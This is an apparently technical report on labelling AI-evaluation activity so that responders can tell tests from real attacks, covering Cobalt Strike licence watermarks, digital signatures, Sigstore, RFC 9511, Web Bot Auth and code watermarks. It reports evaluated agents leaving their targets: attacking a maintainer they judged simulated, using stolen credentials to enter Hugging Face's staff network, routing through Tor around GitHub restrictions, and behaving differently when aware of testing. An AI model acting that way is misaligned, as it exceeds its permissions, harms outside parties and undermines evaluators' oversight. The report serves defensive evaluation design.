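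A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters more if the model acts on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure of this from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity with interpretability tools, and a judge then scored how strongly awareness of the test was connected to what the model did. Awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect.

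peralice's result suggests that a visible marker can change a model's behavior even if the model already suspects a test. The extra line changed what Fable 5.2 did, although cheema describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the most situationally aware of Anthropic's recent models. An evaluator who wants to use a visible marker could run some of the tasks with it and some without, and compare the results.

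Checking the model's written reasoning would be an easier way to tell whether it noticed the marker, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. This method may also become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

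### When a label encourages an attack

A visible label can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model's suspicion that it is in an alignment test from its belief that its surroundings are simulated. A model that suspects a test may hold back and so look safer than it is, while one that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely, since a simulated victim can't be hurt. The word "test" on a file or an account supports both ideas, and the evaluator can't control which one the model adopts.

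GPT-6 Astra correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its simulated runs. It tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs. The experiment can't show how many of those attempts it would have made if it had believed the outsider was real.

In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the false statement that Claude was in a simulation without internet access was a kind of test label. A harness that labeled everything the agent handled "simulated environment" would have repeated the error throughout the run and given Mythos 5 one more reason to mistake the real internet for a simulation.

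Mythos 5 seems especially ready to accept such reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the longer it had been working on the task, the more often it said that the maintainer in AISI's incident was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. Every clearly invalid argument they found, from any model, favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. A label containing the word "test" would have been a better reason to believe this than most of the ones the models gave.

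Careful wording might reduce the danger. A label could say that an AI agent wrote this file during a security test and that any system it reaches may be real, without calling the surroundings a simulation. But wording alone is weak protection, because Mythos 5 kept attacking in AISI's replays after reading much plainer statements that the maintainer was real.

Hiding the marker from the agent would be safer. The harness could add a random string to each file as it leaves the test, and the evaluator could keep a list of which string belongs to which run. If the agent later downloaded the file, it would see only meaningless characters. A stranger would see the same thing and would need somewhere to look the string up. An outsider couldn't forge the string before the first file got out, but after that anyone who found the file could copy the string into something else.

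## Signed and licensed attack tools: Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool, has used a marker of this kind for years. The marker is a number that outsiders can't interpret, though the seller can presumably match it to a licence. Red teams buy the tool to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Criminals use it for real intrusions, mostly with unlicensed copies, so responders have had a lot of practice working out whose copy they have found.

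### The number in each copy

An operator controls Cobalt Strike from a team server and installs a program called Beacon on each machine they break into. Beacon contacts the team server for instructions. Sometimes a much smaller program, the stager, runs first and downloads Beacon.

The team server puts a four-byte Customer ID in both the stager and Beacon, according to Cobalt Strike's *License Authorization Files*. Analysts usually call this number a watermark, but it is unrelated to the statistical watermarks that developers can put in a language model's output. In a stager, it is the last four bytes, which are all zeros in copies made with the trial version. In Beacon, it is one of the settings, which are normally scrambled, so an analyst needs a tool to read it. The number doesn't appear in network traffic, so a responder who has only traffic logs can't check it.

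Fortra, the company that owns Cobalt Strike, also tells red teams how to stop outsiders from using the licence ID to link their servers. Each run of the update program fetches a licence file with a new ID, so a team can give each server a different ID by giving it its own file. A red team could tell its client which ID to expect during an exercise, but that ID would be out of date as soon as the team updated its server.

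### What analysts learn from it

*Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* (Hu, 2022) describes 128,340 beacons collected from more than 24,000 team servers. Hu's team found the servers by scanning the internet, then sent each one the request a stager would send and saved the reply. People who crack Cobalt Strike usually replace the watermark with a fixed value, so the same number turns up on many unrelated servers. Hu considers a beacon most likely malicious if it has one of the 50 most common watermarks. The beacons from break-ins the team had investigated did have known-bad watermarks.

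Other analysts work in a similar way. *1768.py Version 0.0.7* (Stevens, 2021) added a list of licence numbers to a free tool for reading beacons. For each number seen on more than one server in a month, the list gives counts of addresses and encryption keys. A rare number can also be useful. In *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity*, the security company Hunt.io used one to connect several team servers.

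All this helps analysts recognise attackers, but recognising a legitimate test is much harder, because a watermark that isn't on any bad list may still belong to a criminal. Hu reports that the ransomware gang Conti spent $60,000 on a valid copy, and the watermark on such a copy has no history of misuse. Hu's collection also leaves out well-hidden servers and any beacons altered too heavily for the team's software to read, so it misses careful criminals and careful red teams.

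Gen Digital points out that many of the IDs come from cracked or leaked versions, so even a known ID may identify only the version and not the person using it. *Google provides rules to detect tens of cracked versions of Cobalt Strike* (Paganini, 2022) reports that Google found 34 different hacked releases in use in 2022.

People who crack the software also look for markers to remove. The trial version's Beacon contains the EICAR test file, and ReliaQuest describes criminals stripping it out along with the copy protection. Hu's team found a better-hidden marker, a field in Beacon that holds a fingerprint of the customer's copy of the release notes. Fortra's server apparently gives each customer a copy with slightly different spaces at the ends of the lines. In some pirated beacons the fingerprint field was all zeros or missing, so somebody had probably noticed the marker.

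The four-byte watermark isn't protected against forgery either. A criminal is unlikely to guess a particular red team's number, because there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, but anyone who obtains one of the team's beacons can read the number and copy it. None of these sources describes a criminal doing so. That may be because few responders would ignore a beacon based on its watermark, so copying one would achieve little.

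### The campaign against unlicensed copies

In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, which health organisations use to share security information, to act against servers running unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced the campaign the following month. The three organisations could notify internet providers and national response teams, which then helped take the servers offline.

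Police forces joined in through Operation Morpheus, which Britain's National Crime Agency led and Europol coordinated. Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024) covers the main week of action, 24 to 28 June 2024. Police reported 690 addresses to providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) were offline by the end of the week.

By Fortra's own figures, the number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80% in the two years to March 2025. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* adds that the partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time from finding a server to taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

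Criminals kept using the tool, though. Recorded Future (2026) still ranked it first among offensive security tools in 2025, with a shrinking share. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026), which counts the servers that criminals use to control infected machines, shows a much sharper drop of 68%, from 3,451 Cobalt Strike servers in the second half of 2025 to 1,110 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period Sliver, a free open-source tool for the same purpose, rose from 1,904 to 3,008 and took first place.

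Spamhaus doesn't know whether the crackdown caused the fall or attackers changed tools. A Fortra manager had told ITPro that some would move to less popular tools. Sliver's increase was a little under half the size of Cobalt Strike's decrease, so switching could explain a good part of the fall.

The earlier figure may also have been too high. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a burst of new servers in December 2025, with 407 on one network on the busiest day. Censys thinks only three or four physical machines were using hundreds of addresses. If Spamhaus counted the addresses separately, the real fall was smaller than 68%.

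The move to Sliver leaves responders with less information. Sliver is free, so there is no customer number to look for and no seller who could trace one.

Even a seller who can trace a licence can't always stop its use. In December 2026 Fortra revoked every current Cobalt Strike licence key after what it calls an AI-driven cybersecurity event, though it believes neither customer information nor the download packages were affected. Harrison (2026), in *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance*, tells customers in the middle of a test that version 4.13 will keep working until their licence expires. Version 4.13.1 rejects the old licences, but a running team server checks only the licence file on its own disk and doesn't contact Fortra. A beacon made under a revoked licence could therefore still come from a legitimate test for months after the revocation.

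### FireEye's stolen tools

A red team that writes its own tools doesn't have the problem of cracked copies unless someone steals the tools. On 8 December 2020 the security company FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored attacker had taken its red team's tools. FireEye didn't know whether the attacker meant to use them or publish them, so it published detection rules that anyone could load into their security software. IBM (2020) counted more than 300, including rules for Yara, which searches files for patterns, and Snort, which does the same for network traffic.

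The rules amounted to a public list of test tools, which let defenders find the tools without waiting for an attack. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, said that there had been no reports of malicious use by then and that the tools contained no zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

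A match with one of the rules doesn't show who is using the tool. It might be FireEye's own team on a paid test, the thief, or someone unconnected to the theft, since IBM notes that many of the tools were already public. A defender who investigates every match doesn't need to know which beforehand. But if a company had used the same rules to suppress alerts during a FireEye test, the thief could have worked there unnoticed.

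An AI evaluator could publish similar rules for tools that its agents have left in public, such as those in the Hugging Face datasets. The rules would have to match something the agents are unlikely to change. They would also set off alarms if the evaluator's own agents used the tools again.

### How a digital signature works

Anyone can write Cobalt Strike's four-byte watermark. A digital signature is harder to forge because making one requires a secret key that isn't needed to check it. Files, short statements and web requests can all be signed, and some websites already require signed requests.

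Signing starts with a hash, a short fixed-length value calculated from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash of 64 characters. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. The Cobalt Strike website lists the SHA-256 hash of every release, and customers can compare it with the hash of the file they downloaded. A thief can use the same list to check a stolen copy. The list doesn't include the beacons that customers create, because their contents depend on each customer's settings.

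The signer has two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. In RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. If *h* is the hash, the signer calculates the signature *s*:

*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. To verify the signature, the responder hashes the file they found and checks whether

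*s*^*e* mod *n* = *h*

For example, suppose *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7 and the hash is 5. The signer calculates 5⁷ = 78,125 and divides it by 33, which leaves a remainder of 14. This is the signature. The responder calculates 14³ = 2,744 and divides it by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone changes the file and its hash becomes 6, the responder still gets 5 from the signature, which doesn't match the new hash.

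With numbers this small, anyone could work out *d* by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11. Real keys use an *n* of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor in practice, and the software also pads the hash before signing it.

A signature is hard to forge, but editing the signed file invalidates it, even if an agent only renames a variable in a script. Compiling a signed script also produces a new file that the old signature doesn't cover. An attacker can also delete the signature, and most programs will run without one.

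Changing one byte of a signed file usually breaks the signature, but not always. When Windows calculates the hash of a program file, it skips the part that stores the signature, and attackers have hidden data there. A responder should check what a signature covers before relying on it.

### Valid signatures in the wrong hands

A thief who steals a signed tool doesn't need to forge a signature. If FireEye had signed its tools, the stolen copies would have kept valid signatures on every machine where the thief used them, which is called replay. The signatures would have correctly shown that FireEye approved the files at some point, even though FireEye had no part in the thief's use of them.

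Someone who steals the private key can also sign new files. In early 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the chipmaker Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates. Other people soon used them to sign malware, including Cobalt Strike beacons. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them.

Some keys were never exclusive to one holder. Cobalt Strike uses a key pair to protect the traffic between Beacon and the team server, and each new server is supposed to generate its own. NVISO's *Cobalt Strike* (2021) found many servers with the same public key, and therefore the same private key, so a signature made with that key would not identify who made it. It also looked into whether cracked copies came with a ready-made key file.

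A tool that checks signed test markers should also read them as plain text and never run anything in them, even if the signature is valid. In 2025 Fortra disclosed a flaw in GoAnywhere MFT, its file-transfer product, that might let an attacker run commands on the server by sending a licence response with a forged signature that passed as valid. Microsoft saw a ransomware group exploit the flaw.

### A statement about one run

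An evaluator can limit replay by signing a statement about a particular test along with the tool. The statement might contain the tool's hash, the run number 0417, the target network 198.51.100.0/24, and a time window from 09:00 to 17:00 UTC on 14 September. One signature covers all of these details, so nobody can change the date without invalidating the signature.

A responder who finds the tool first verifies the signature with a public key from the evaluator's website, since a forger could supply a false key with the file. They then compare the file's hash with the one in the statement and check whether the affected machine belongs to the target network. Finally, they check the time of the activity in their own logs, because an intruder can change the dates on a file.

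| What happened | Signature | Hash | Target | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test went as planned | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A criminal wrote a false statement for their own malware | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A criminal attached the real statement to other malware | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The agent edited the tool during the test | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A thief used the tool on another company that afternoon | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
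| The agent left the target network and broke into another company | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A thief used the tool on the same network a month later | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A thief used the tool on the same network that afternoon | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A thief signed a new statement with the stolen private key | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The statement exposes most replays, because a replay passes only if the thief attacks the right network on the right day. It can't expose a thief who does that, or one who has the key. A narrow time window makes replays harder, but if the test runs an hour past it, the evaluator's own activity fails the time check.

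A failed check doesn't prove that a criminal was there, because an edited tool gives the same results as a criminal's malware with a copied statement, and an escaped agent gives the same results as a thief. Hugging Face's case would have been in the table's sixth row, if the statement had reached the company at all. The company would have learned from the valid signature and wrong target that it was outside the test and whom to call.

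Passing all four checks doesn't make the activity safe either, just as tracing the June scan to ExploitGym didn't make OpenAI's test safe.

Naming the target can be sensitive because it reveals that the company is being attacked and when its defenders will be busy. The evaluator could replace the name with a hash of the name combined with a random value. If the statement includes the random value, any company can check whether it is the target, but an outsider can also find the target by trying company names one by one. If only the client has the value, an outside victim can't check the target.

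The evaluator also has to keep the private key away from the agent. A separate signing service could take the target and time window from the approved test plan and accept only the file's hash from the harness. If the agent could set the target and time window, it could get a valid statement for any target it chose.

### in-toto and Sigstore

Software developers already have tools for most of this, such as in-toto, an open framework for signed records of how a piece of software was made. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, such as writing and compiling the code, and names who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files. A verifier can then check that authorized people did each step and that nobody swapped a file between steps.

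in-toto also has a general format for signed statements. One part identifies a file by its hash, and the other holds whatever the signer wants to claim about it. An evaluator could put the run, target and time window in the second part, though other evaluators and responders would have to agree on the names of the fields.

The chain of records could partly solve the problem of edited tools. If the agent changes a script inside the harness, the harness can sign a record linking the old hash to the new one. A responder who finds the new version could then trace it back to run 0417. This doesn't work if the agent edits the script on a machine it has broken into, because the harness doesn't detect the change.

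Sigstore, another open project, reduces the damage from stolen keys. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as an email account, and receives a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes. The signing software creates a new private key for each signature and discards it afterwards. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can alter without detection, so a verifier can confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

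An old Sigstore key is useless to a thief, but a thief who takes over the evaluator's email account can request a new certificate. The evaluator will notice only if someone watches the log for signatures the evaluator didn't make. Replay still works, because a copied file keeps its valid signature.

Sigstore also issues certificates to anyone who can log in. Claude opened an email account during the PyPI run, and an agent with such an account could obtain a valid signature under an invented name. Responders therefore need to know beforehand which identity the evaluator signs with.

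The public log can also reveal a test, because anyone can look up an evaluator's identity there and see that it has just signed something, even if the log holds only a hash of the statement. For a red-team exercise meant to surprise the defenders, the evaluator would have to run a private log and give responders access when they call.

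## Network traffic that names its sender

A responder who has only traffic logs can't read Cobalt Strike's licence number. Researchers who scan the internet have tried putting a marker in the traffic itself. A researcher counts the servers with a certain flaw by sending a small message, or probe, to millions of addresses and noting which ones answer. Criminals look for victims the same way, so research scans also set off alarms.

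### A page that explains the probe

*Attribution of Internet Probes* (Vyncke, 2023), also known as RFC 9511, proposes that researchers publish a short text file with a contact address, an expiry date and a one-line description of the study. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, but this document is only advice.

Researchers can include the file's web address in the probe. They can also put the file on the sending machine at a fixed location, /.well-known/probing.txt, so a responder who receives a probe from 192.0.2.1 can look for the file at that address.

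The file on the sending machine is harder to fake than a web address in the probe. Anyone can write a stranger's web address in a probe, and Vyncke warns that the stranger may then get angry phone calls. To fake the file, an attacker has to control the machine that answers at the sending address. An attacker can forge the sending address of a single message, but the reply then goes to the address's real owner, so forging it doesn't help an attacker who needs the reply.

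Attackers can still describe their own machines as research scanners, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *Whose packet is it anyway* points out. Someone who takes over a real researcher's machine also gets its genuine description. Vyncke therefore tells recipients who can't confirm a probe's label to treat the probe as unlabeled.

A fixed string in every labelled probe would make the labels easier to find, but Vyncke advises against one because equipment along the route might handle those probes differently.

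### Few scanners identify themselves

It isn't clear how many researchers use RFC 9511, but many scanners don't even set up reverse DNS, a simpler step that lets anyone look up the name that belongs to an address. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) examined 1,407 scanning addresses of four search engines for internet-connected devices. Only Shodan and Censys had reverse DNS names, though not for all of their addresses. People who received scans from the other two, FOFA and ZoomEye, couldn't tell who had sent them.

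The largest operator in *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) scanned from more than 3,000 addresses. Many had no reverse DNS name, and no web page explained who the operator was or how to opt out. After the researchers contacted it, the operator gave most of the machines reverse DNS names but still didn't add a web page, which looks more like neglect than concealment.

Some researchers can't put a file on the sending machine. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners* (2025) found that 55% of the sources scanning the networks it monitored were RIPE Atlas probes, which are small measurement devices hosted by volunteers. A researcher who orders a measurement doesn't control the volunteer's address. The study also concluded that three out of four of the heaviest scanners were probably malicious because they came from hosting networks and had no visible link to research, though a careless researcher's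 scanner could fit that description too.

Other researchers stay anonymous on purpose. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024), from the makers of the ZMap scanning program, asks researchers to publish their IP addresses and be easy to contact, but accepts unlabelled scans for work such as tracking a particular attacker.

### Headers for bug hunters

Bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders to find flaws in live systems. Some ask testers to add a header, a line of text sent with a web request. *Custom Header Required*, a notice from the financial technology company FIS, asks for "X-Bug-Bounty:" followed by the tester's username, so that staff can distinguish test traffic from other traffic in their logs. Testers who leave it out face "a reduced payout of 75%".

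An attacker can easily add the same header as a tester, with any username. Ullrich (2025), in *X-Request-Purpose*, reports such headers in requests to honeypots, which are decoy machines for attracting attackers. Two of the headers, for different bounty platforms, contained the username "plusultra". Some of the honeypots were on company networks that may have invited testing, so the sender could have been a genuine tester. Ullrich advises ignoring the header and judging the rest of the request.

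A responder could ask the platform about the username plusultra, but a criminal may have borrowed it from a real member. The bounty platform HackerOne also offers a gateway that sends testers' traffic from dedicated addresses. Those addresses are better evidence than a username, because a criminal would have to get into the gateway to send traffic from them.

The header may also be missing from the responder's logs, since many web servers don't record unusual headers unless configured to. Intigriti, another platform, lets companies ask for the label in the user agent instead. This header normally contains the browser's name and version, and servers commonly log it.

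### Signing each web request

Web Bot Auth makes such a label hard to forge by adding a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, and Major for Google. They designed the protocol for honest bots that want websites to recognise them, such as search crawlers and AI assistants, but an evaluator could use it too. Suppose an evaluator at tests.example sends a request to shop.example:

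1. Beforehand, the evaluator creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed location on tests.example.
2. The evaluator's software puts together a short text containing the name shop.example, the address tests.example, the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It signs this text with the private key.
3. It adds three headers to the request. One holds the signature, one lists what the signature covers, and one, Signature-Agent, gives the address where the public key is kept.
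4. shop.example fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, rebuilds the text from the request it received, and checks the signature.

A criminal can write tests.example in the Signature-Agent header but can't sign as tests.example. However, they can register a similar name and produce a valid signature for it. Meunier and Major stress that a valid signature gives no information about who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission. It also doesn't show that an AI model was involved, since an ordinary script can use an agent's identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes.

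A signature that meets only the draft's minimum is easy to replay, because it must cover the site's name but not the page, the type of request or the content. If the evaluator signs a harmless request for shop.example's home page, anyone who can read that site's incoming traffic can copy the signature headers. Until the signature expires, they can attach those headers to an attack on shop.example, and the attack will appear to come from the evaluator.

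Meunier and Major recommend a signature lifetime of no more than 24 hours. *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol, reports that Cloudflare recommends about a minute. An evaluator should also sign the page address, the request type and a hash of the content, all of which the draft allows.

### Finding out whose key it is

A verified signature from tests.example doesn't help a responder who has never heard of tests.example. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (October 2025) proposed a registry format for this problem. A registry is a plain text file that lists the web addresses of public keys. Anyone can publish one, and a website can import several. Each sender can also publish a card with its name, contact address, purpose and expected number of requests.

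The card's format was still changing in 2026. The June version, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), takes the card's fields from OAuth, an existing standard for letting one service use another. According to *web-bot-auth*, the Web Bot Auth working group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, but Meunier and Major's text of 1 September is still a working draft.

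Few agents sign their requests so far. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Google began signing some of its agents' requests in 2026, but in *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* it advises websites to keep checking network addresses as well. Because so little traffic is signed, a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature, as Meunier and Major point out.

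An institution such as AISI could publish a registry containing only the keys of known evaluators. A responder who found tests.example in a request could look it up there and get a contact address. Senders write their own cards, so the registry's publisher would have to check the details. The registry would show who runs tests, but not whether a test was under way.

### Signing at a gateway

As with signed statements, the agent must not have access to the private key. The evaluator can send all outgoing traffic through a separate gateway that holds the key and adds the signature. Since July, OpenAI has tightened its network gateways, with controls meant to stop test workloads from changing them. Those gateways are there to block traffic, but a gateway like this would also be a good place to label the traffic it lets out.

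Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt each request before signing it. The evaluator configures the agent's machine to trust a certificate that the gateway controls. The gateway then takes the place of the website, reads and signs the request, and forwards it to the real site over a separate encrypted connection. Some programs accept only the real site's certificate, so they would stop working. The gateway should block any connection it can't read, or the agent could use encryption to avoid having its traffic signed.

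The draft lets a sender sign additional headers, so the gateway could include a contact address and a run number. Signing at the gateway makes the label less likely to reveal the test, because the agent wouldn't see these headers in its own requests. It could still discover them by contacting a public website that sends back the headers it receives, and it might notice the unusual certificate.

### What reaches the victim

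The table assumes that the gateway signs every web request it can read and lets other traffic through.

| How the agent reaches the victim | What the victim receives | Who receives the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | A signed request | The victim |
| Directly, with a stolen account | A signed request in the account holder's name | The victim |
| Through a machine it has taken over | An unsigned request from that machine | The machine's owner |
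| Through a website that fetches pages | An unsigned request from that website | The website |
| Through Tor | An unsigned request from a Tor machine | Nobody |

Even if a signature arrives, it may go unnoticed because most sites don't check for one. A responder checking it weeks later needs the complete headers and the public key, which the evaluator may have replaced by then. Meunier and Major tell senders to remove expired keys from the published list, so an evaluator should keep the old ones available somewhere else.

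When an agent signs a request sent from a stolen account, the signature and the account name disagree, so the service that receives the request can tell that it came from an evaluator and not from the customer. Other users of the service don't see the signature. If AISI had signed its agent's requests to GitHub, GitHub would have received the signature, but Demir would have seen only the pull request.

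A request's signature is no longer valid after it passes through a relay, even if the relay copies the headers. When the agent asks relay.example to fetch a page from shop.example, the gateway signs a request to relay.example. If the relay passes the signature on, the check at shop.example fails because the signature covers relay.example's name. The copied header would still contain the evaluator's web address, but anyone could have written it there, so it would only give responders a reason to call the evaluator. A signature remains valid through an ordinary proxy that forwards the request unchanged.

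In July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to connect their relay to Hugging Face's private staff network. From then on, some of their traffic came from inside that network, where nobody would look for an outside tester's label.

Tor wraps each request in several layers of encryption before it leaves the agent's machine, so the gateway cannot sign the request. AISI reports that its agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. An evaluator who relies on signatures has to block Tor.

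### Traffic that isn't a web request

Web Bot Auth works only for web requests. An agent can also attack through remote logins, databases or email, and some of these leave little room for a label. SSH, the usual way to log in to a Linux server remotely, begins with a line of plain text that names the program in use. The evaluator could add a contact address to that line, but only in the agent's own SSH program, because both sides later check that they saw the same line and the login fails if a gateway has changed it.

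RFC 9511 covers some of this traffic, with examples that put a web address, an email address and a phone number inside pings (short messages that test whether a machine is reachable) and inside the first message of an ordinary connection. Some machines discard messages that contain this extra text, which can spoil a measurement. In a test of attack skills, the agent could therefore fail to reach a machine that an attacker sending unlabelled traffic would reach.

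The sending address is visible even when the traffic is encrypted. An evaluator could reserve a few fixed addresses for tests only, give them reverse DNS names and put a probing.txt file on each. Vyncke warns that this may not work when many machines share one public address, but an evaluator who runs the gateway can host the file there. The file would identify the evaluator, and the gateway's records could link the connection time to a run. Like the signature, the address is lost once the agent goes through a relay.

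### Whether sites would let the traffic in

Web Bot Auth is partly meant to help websites decide which bots to admit. Google's guide explains how to put Google's agents on an allowlist. CHEQ, which sells bot-detection software, reports that Shopify lets signed bots make more requests. Similarly, Intigriti says that companies running bug-bounty programmes can give extra privileges to accounts registered with its testers' special email addresses.

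If a site admitted signed traffic without checking who had signed it, an agent under test would face weaker defences than a criminal does. This would put the site in more danger and lead the evaluator to overestimate what the model can do. Google also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer a request first, check the signature afterwards, and apply any penalty to later requests, but an attack could already have succeeded by then.

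An AI developer could make this worse by signing test traffic with the key that its commercial product uses. Every site that admits the product would then admit the agents under test. Meunier and Major advise against using one key for different purposes, so a developer should give evaluations their own key and web address. The example keys in the underlying standard are unsuitable for a test because the private keys are public, so anyone can sign with them.

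A site that hasn't agreed to a test has no reason to admit traffic with an evaluation label, so it should block the traffic and tell the evaluator. If sites did this, criminals would gain nothing by copying the label, just as they gain nothing by copying the EICAR string. But blocking would give the agent a reason to look for a relay, so the evaluator would have to respond quickly. The gateway can read the site's replies as well as the agent's requests, so it could stop the run after the first refusal.

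## Watermarks in code written by language models

A gateway can sign the requests an agent sends, but the signature doesn't stay with a script or package that the agent leaves behind. The software that runs a language model can mark those files by using a secret key to slightly bias the model's choice of words. Anyone with the key can later test a text for the bias. The model doesn't have to add a label, so there is none for it to read, omit or delete. But only the model's operator can apply the mark, so evaluators that test other companies' models, such as AISI and Irregular, would need the developer's help.

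Some developers, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, already watermark their models' ordinary output, according to *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026). *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that Anthropic started with models released after 2 August 2026, so Claude's mlflow-ui package from July predates the marking. Neither paper tests watermarks in code, which is much harder to mark than prose.

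### How the mark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, add a step before the draw. The software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list, then raises the scores of the green tokens a little. The split looks random to anyone without the key and changes with every token, so readers don't notice it. A detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, without needing the model or the prompt. It then calculates

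*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*T g* (1 − *g*))

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is how many of them are green, and *g* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about *gT* green tokens, and the square root is the typical chance variation around that number. With a threshold of 4, the detector should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

Suppose an agent writes a script of 200 tokens, *g* is 0.5, and 140 tokens are green. About 100 would be green by chance, so *z* = 40/√50, or about 5.7, and the detector detects the mark. If someone replaces half the tokens with unmarked text, about 70 of the remaining tokens and 50 of the new ones are green, for a total of 120. *z* then falls to about 2.8, below the threshold.

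This calculation ignores the fact that changing a token also changes the list for the token after it. If the replaced half is one continuous block, this has little effect. If the replacements are scattered at random, only about 50 of the surviving tokens still follow their original neighbour, and the green count drops to about 110 and *z* to 1.4.

Short texts are also a problem, because a text that is 70% green needs 100 tokens to reach a *z* of 4. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the formula can also give too many false alarms. One cause is repetition, since a pair of tokens that happens to score green does so every time it appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair only once, which would make sense for code.

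### Why code carries a weak signal

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the line `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]` as an example of text that is hard to mark, because after the first few tokens a person and a model would write almost the same thing. When one token is nearly certain, a small boost to the green list doesn't change the output, and a large one can force a wrong token and break the program. Code that an agent copies from an existing tool carries little watermark signal for the same reason.

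Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, responded by marking only the tokens the model was unsure about. They tested this method, SWEET, on Python problems with StarCoder, which solved 33.4% of one problem set without a watermark. They allowed each method to lose about a tenth of the correct solutions and kept false positives below 5%. Under those limits, the original method detected 40% of the marked solutions and SWEET detected 84%. On a second problem set, DS-1000, SWEET detected only 38%.

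A newer method, STONE, leaves syntax unmarked. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) tested it on 820 short Python solutions after correcting three errors in STONE's software. STONE detected 42.8% of the marked code at a 1% false-positive rate, and 60.4% at 5%.

A chance match misleads a responder as much as a forgery does, so the false-positive rate can replace the forgery rate in the formula from the start of the report. If 1 in 1,000 files that responders find comes from a test, a file that STONE flags at a 1% false-positive rate has only about a 4% chance of coming from a test. During a red-team exercise that accounts for half of all files found, a flagged file has about a 98% chance of coming from the test, but an unflagged file still has a 37% chance.

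A mark can also stop an exploit from working, which makes the model look less capable than it is. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) compares its own mark with four earlier ones, each carrying an eight-bit message, enough to number 256 test runs. DeepSeek-Coder solved 34.8% of problems without a mark, between 2.4% and 16.5% with the earlier marks, and 27.0% with SynMark. SynMark's detector read 87% of the bits correctly. If the errors are independent, it would read all eight correctly only about a third of the time, so the mark would be an unreliable way to record a run number.

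The models in these experiments are small. A stronger model may be more certain of its next token, which would leave less room for a mark. Desyatirikov also cites earlier findings that watermarks can make models follow instructions less well and can shift their alignment, in directions that vary by model. A hidden mark could therefore affect the behaviour being tested even if the agent never notices it.

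### What editing does to the mark

The experiments below used different models and thresholds, so each row is useful mainly for its own before and after.

| Experiment | Mark | Change to the code | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | Original method | Five renamed identifiers | 79% | 57% |
| Suresh and colleagues | Original method | Five added error-handling blocks | 79% | 22% |
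| Suresh and colleagues | One fixed green list | Five renamed identifiers | 76% | 20% |
| Lin and colleagues | SWEET | Comments and explanations removed | 87% | 16% |
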